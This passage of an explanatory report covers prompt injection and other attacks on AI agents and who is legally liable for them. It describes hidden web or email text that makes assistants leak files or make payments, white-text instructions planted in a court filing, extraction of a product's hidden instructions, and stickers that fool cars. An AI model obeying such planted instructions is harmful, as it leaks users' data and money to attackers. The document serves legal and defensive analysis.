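One possible explanation is that criminals have little reason to bother. Proofpoint suspects that they have not changed their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Google adds that injection used to be considered exotic and difficult, and that even compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. The web scans fit this explanation, since they found very few attempts at theft. But the scans searched public pages, while EchoLeak and the tools Proofpoint found use email and calendars. Low motive is therefore the best explanation for what the scans found on the public web, but it is much less certain for private inboxes.

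Another explanation is that the protections work. Agents may lack the permissions an attacker needs, or a filter or approval step may stop the attack. Closed models rarely obeyed real injections, which is consistent with this, but the test used mostly crude text. Persistent attackers have done much better against protected systems in laboratories, so if many skilled attackers are trying, protections alone probably can't explain the gap.

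The harm may instead be happening unnoticed. Existing data make this hard to rule out, because a successful theft by an agent can look like ordinary work. But unnoticed harm does not explain why so few criminals seem to be attempting attacks through public pages, except to the extent that the scans missed skilled attackers.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results if someone collects the right evidence:

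| Evidence | Little motive | Effective protections | Unnoticed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy agents with weak protection, placed where criminals would find them | Few attacks | Many attacks, and many successes | Many attacks, and many successes |
| Fake passwords in the mailboxes of real, protected agents, with an alarm if anyone uses them | Few alarms | Few alarms | Many alarms |
| Old activity logs from randomly chosen companies | Few injections | Many injections that failed | Thefts that nobody had noticed |

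The decoys would have to receive email and calendar invitations as well as browse the web, or they would repeat the scans' main omission. Investigators would need to search the logs for transfers that no user had requested, not just for suspicious phrases. If they relied on an injection detector, they could mistake unnoticed thefts for an absence of attacks, since such detectors can miss most malicious emails.

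## Who must prevent these attacks and who pays for the harm

People harmed through a compromised AI system often can't find the attacker, so any money they recover will usually come from a company that could have prevented the attack, or from a bank or insurer.

When a criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, the main complaint against the provider is that it allowed this misuse. When hidden text in an email makes an office worker's assistant leak contracts, the worker has done nothing wrong, so the complaint is that the companies behind the assistant failed to secure it for the people relying on it. The model's developer could have trained it better to ignore planted instructions. The deployer, the organisation that put the assistant to work, could have stopped it from sending files to strangers. If the attacker got in through a tampered component, its supplier may also be at fault.

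Prosecuting criminals who use AI doesn't settle what companies owe when their agents are hijacked. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs US prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order might cover someone who hijacks another person's agent to steal data, but it doesn't require companies to make their agents hard to hijack.

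### Hidden text on a public web page

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), contains two offences that might apply to attacks that use hidden text. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The other is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer.

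The access offence is a poor fit for attacks that use hidden text. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with some access to a computer exceed it only if they obtain information from areas closed to them. Using permitted access for a bad purpose is not enough. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that hiding text on one's own page is not an offence under this rule, because the attacker writes only on that page and the agent reads it with access its user gave it, so neither enters an area closed to them.

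Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, also doubt that the offence applies, because the person who accesses the data is an innocent user who did not intend to access it. They consider the counterargument that the user is merely a conduit for the attacker, but warn that this theory is novel and a court might reject it.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose assistant shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order against the assistant because the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent Perplexity screenshots from the customer's computer and received directions in return, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.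 The ruling was preliminary, and the court noted that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result.

Nobody had hijacked the agent in that case, so lawyers could use the ruling to argue either side of a hijacking case. A commentary in the Harvard JOLT Digest argues that who accessed the data depends on whose purpose the access serves. By that test, the attacker would be the one who accessed the data, because a hijacked agent serves the attacker's purpose. But the court also considered which computers communicated with each other, and an attacker who hijacks an agent through a web page never contacts the victim's mailbox.

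The damage offence doesn't depend on access, but the CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Albert and colleagues report that courts generally don't count a leak of confidential information as damage. Hidden text that makes an agent delete files is therefore easier to prosecute under this offence than hidden text that makes it send the files to a thief. A defendant could also argue that ordinary English on a web page is not a "command" in the technical sense. In a 2008 case about students who planned a talk on riding the Boston subway for free, a judge favoured a narrow, technical reading of the offence's wording, but the parties settled before the court issued a written opinion.

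British law applies more readily to attacks that use hidden text. Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that one knows to be unauthorised. The offender doesn't have to enter the computer. Someone who plants text to make a stranger's agent hand over files intends the agent's computer to perform such a function, and has no consent from anyone entitled to give it.

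The defence might rely on an older case, described in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance, in which two police officers had an operator look up records on the police computer for their private use. The court found no section 1 offence. The House of Lords later suggested that the officers had merely asked someone else to obtain the information, and that the operator had authority to answer such requests. A hijacked agent also responds to a request using access it already has. The comparison is weak, though, because the operator was a person who chose to act, whereas an agent is software running on a computer.

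Section 3 of the British Act covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or who is reckless about doing so. According to the prosecutors' guidance, making a computer record that information came from one person when it came from another impairs the reliability of its data. A stranger who makes an AI agent falsely remember that a colleague has a new email address would probably be impairing the reliability of its data too.

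No US or UK court appears to have decided a criminal case about hidden text of this kind. The closest decision is from a Brazilian labour court, which in May 2026 fined two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), or 10% of the value of their case. Bush and Gray report in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that the lawyers had used white text on a white background in a court filing to instruct an AI, which helps judges draft decisions, to contest the filing only superficially. The AI detected and blocked the text, but the court held that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted it. The decision rests on lawyers' duties to a court, and a criminal who hides text on a website doesn't have those duties.

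US civil courts have also had little chance to rule. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused its competitor Doximity of using prompts to extract the hidden instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. The case was on hold for mediation when Bush and Gray wrote. OpenEvidence settled a similar suit in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

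### A sticker on a road sign

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) imagine that the founder of a self-driving car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign, hits another vehicle and injures someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted "information" from the sign to the car and endangered the public. US courts have read the CFAA broadly when public safety was at risk. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court treated a radio signal that jammed police communications as a transmission. The defence would reply that the founder bypassed no security, and that a camera is supposed to take in whatever is in front of it. Calo and colleagues consider the two arguments about equally strong.

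They also worry that a conviction could threaten other people. If changing a sign to mislead a car's camera is hacking, then wearing make-up to mislead a face-recognition camera looks much like hacking too, and the CFAA provides no clear basis for punishing only the first.

In Britain, section 3 may not apply because it requires an act "in relation to a computer". The founder clearly meant to impair the car's computer but touched only a sign. If a court accepted that placing the sticker was such an act, the founder could face a much heavier penalty under section 3ZA, which covers acts that risk serious damage or cause it, directly or indirectly. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the act causes a significant risk of death or injury.

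Prosecutors may never need to settle whether computer-crime law covers stickers on road signs, because older laws already protect the signs. In England and Wales, interfering with a traffic sign in an obviously dangerous way is an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988, whether a person or a machine reads the sign. US states also prohibit defacing signs. The gap in computer-crime law matters more for hidden text than for stickers, because no comparable law stops people from hiding text in their own ordinary web pages.

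### Security duties in the European Union

Criminal law mostly concerns the attacker. Calo and colleagues point out that the CFAA creates no liability for designing or making a vulnerable product. The EU's AI Act places security duties on companies that supply AI systems, but the strictest apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or medical devices.

Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It names data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Suppliers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

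Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which seems broad enough to include a planted instruction. From the user's point of view, a model that follows such an instruction has made a mistake, though a supplier could argue that following an instruction isn't one.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The recruiter's agent described earlier, which compared forty CVs, would be a stand-alone system. If it leaked the CVs today, the applicants could not rely on Article 15. They might still have a claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires appropriate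 security for personal data and lets people claim compensation.

A shopping agent is not on the high-risk list, so Article 15 won't cover it even after 2027, but other laws may. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists several that can apply to agents at the same time, including the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main security requirements for digital products start in December 2027.

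The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to type approval, the process by which authorities clear a vehicle model for sale. UN Regulation 155 sets the cybersecurity requirements for that process. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply it. Manufacturers must manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats such as false messages and tampering with the information a sensor collects. It doesn't list stickers on road signs, but manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk.

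### Voluntary standards

Companies that want more detailed guidance can turn to three recent documents, none of which is legally binding by itself.

| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Published in January 2025 | Securing AI systems, with separate tasks for developers, system operators and data custodians |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard, published in January 2026 | Securing AI systems, based on the UK code |
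| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, published in December 2025 | Securing AI, using AI in defence and thwarting attacks that use AI |

The UK code has 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. They include securing the supply chain, documenting where data came from and monitoring how a system behaves. The code divides this work between the groups, which helps in deciding who should have prevented an attack. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard. Following that standard doesn't automatically satisfy the AI Act, because the European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that purpose.

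NIST's draft separates attacks on AI from attacks with AI more clearly than either. Its "Secure" part covers the hijacked mail assistant, and its "Thwart" part covers phishing emails written by a chatbot.

Voluntary documents can influence a court's view of what a careful company would have done. Bush and Gray say that regulators and insurers increasingly treat another voluntary NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, as the baseline for reasonable practice.

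### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. If a defect and an attacker together caused the damage, the attacker's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

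These rules could help a pedestrian hit by a car that missed a stop sign because of a sticker. The pedestrian could sue the carmaker and perhaps the maker of a defective component, even without having bought anything from either. The two sides would dispute whether a car that a sticker can fool is defective. In the tests of US-brand cars described earlier, two cars had a stop-sign function, and stickers fooled one of them. The pedestrian's case would be stronger with evidence that a competing model resisted the same sticker, and weaker if the carmaker could show that every car on sale failed.

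In Great Britain the pedestrian may not have to prove any of this. If a vehicle that the law classes as automated causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy breaches, which are the most likely results of hijacking an assistant.

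### A hijacked shopping agent

Suppose a customer tells a browser agent to buy running shoes for at most $150. A web page contains hidden text falsely claiming that new customers must first pay a refundable $900 deposit to an outside account. The agent pays with the customer's saved card, and the money disappears.

The page's author is to blame. In England and Wales, fraud would be a simpler charge than computer misuse, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to a machine, even if no person reads them. An instruction to send $900 that made no false claim would be harder to call fraud. The customer could also sue the author for the money, but the author may be anonymous, abroad or broke.

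The agent's provider is the most promising company to sue because it has a contract with the customer and controls what the agent can do. Khanna argues that the law should require those who deploy agents to take reasonable care against prompt injection, and compares this with the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess. Guess had failed to protect customers adequately against SQL injection.

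The comparison is imperfect because programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, whereas Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be eliminated, according to The Record. The provider would argue that it can't be careless to leave open a vulnerability nobody knows how to close. The customer could rightly reply that ordinary software could have stopped the $900 payment by enforcing the $150 limit, even if no model can ignore every planted instruction.

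A test that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 makes the point more exact. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the provider's million customers would lose $900 this way each year. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $900 = $90,000

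If a spending limit would prevent all of these losses and cost $20,000 a year to run, the provider was careless to leave it out, but not to reject a $5 million retraining programme aimed only at this attack. Courts use the formula as a guide at most, and P is hard to estimate because nobody has good figures for how often such attacks succeed.

Even a careless provider may avoid paying. Its terms of service may exclude liability, although consumer law in the UK and EU limits such terms. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to rely on their contract. The provider might also cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling to argue that the customer made the payment through the agent, but that ruling concerns access under anti-hacking laws, and the court left contract and negligence claims open.

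If another company developed the model, the customer's claim against that developer is weaker, because the two have no contract and a model that occasionally follows a planted instruction is not necessarily worse than its competitors. If the developer had published its success rates for injection attacks, it could argue that it had warned the provider to add safeguards. The claim would be stronger if the developer had hidden a known weakness or advertised the model as immune. The provider is more likely than the customer to have a claim against the developer, under their contract.

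The customer's own conduct, such as turning off the approval step after a clear warning, may reduce the award. If a court put the customer's share of the loss at 20%, they would recover $720 of the $900. The case against the customer would be stronger if the hidden text had made the agent order six pairs of shoes from an honest shop. Most US states have adopted a law under which software can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed, so the shop might insist on payment. The customer would then have to return the shoes or claim the cost from the provider.

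The bank or card issuer may offer a quicker remedy. US and European rules limit what customers lose through payments they didn't authorise. The customer gave the agent the card but never agreed to spend $900, so it is debatable whether they authorised this payment. Few people would sue a technology company over that amount, so the bank's decision may well determine who bears the loss.
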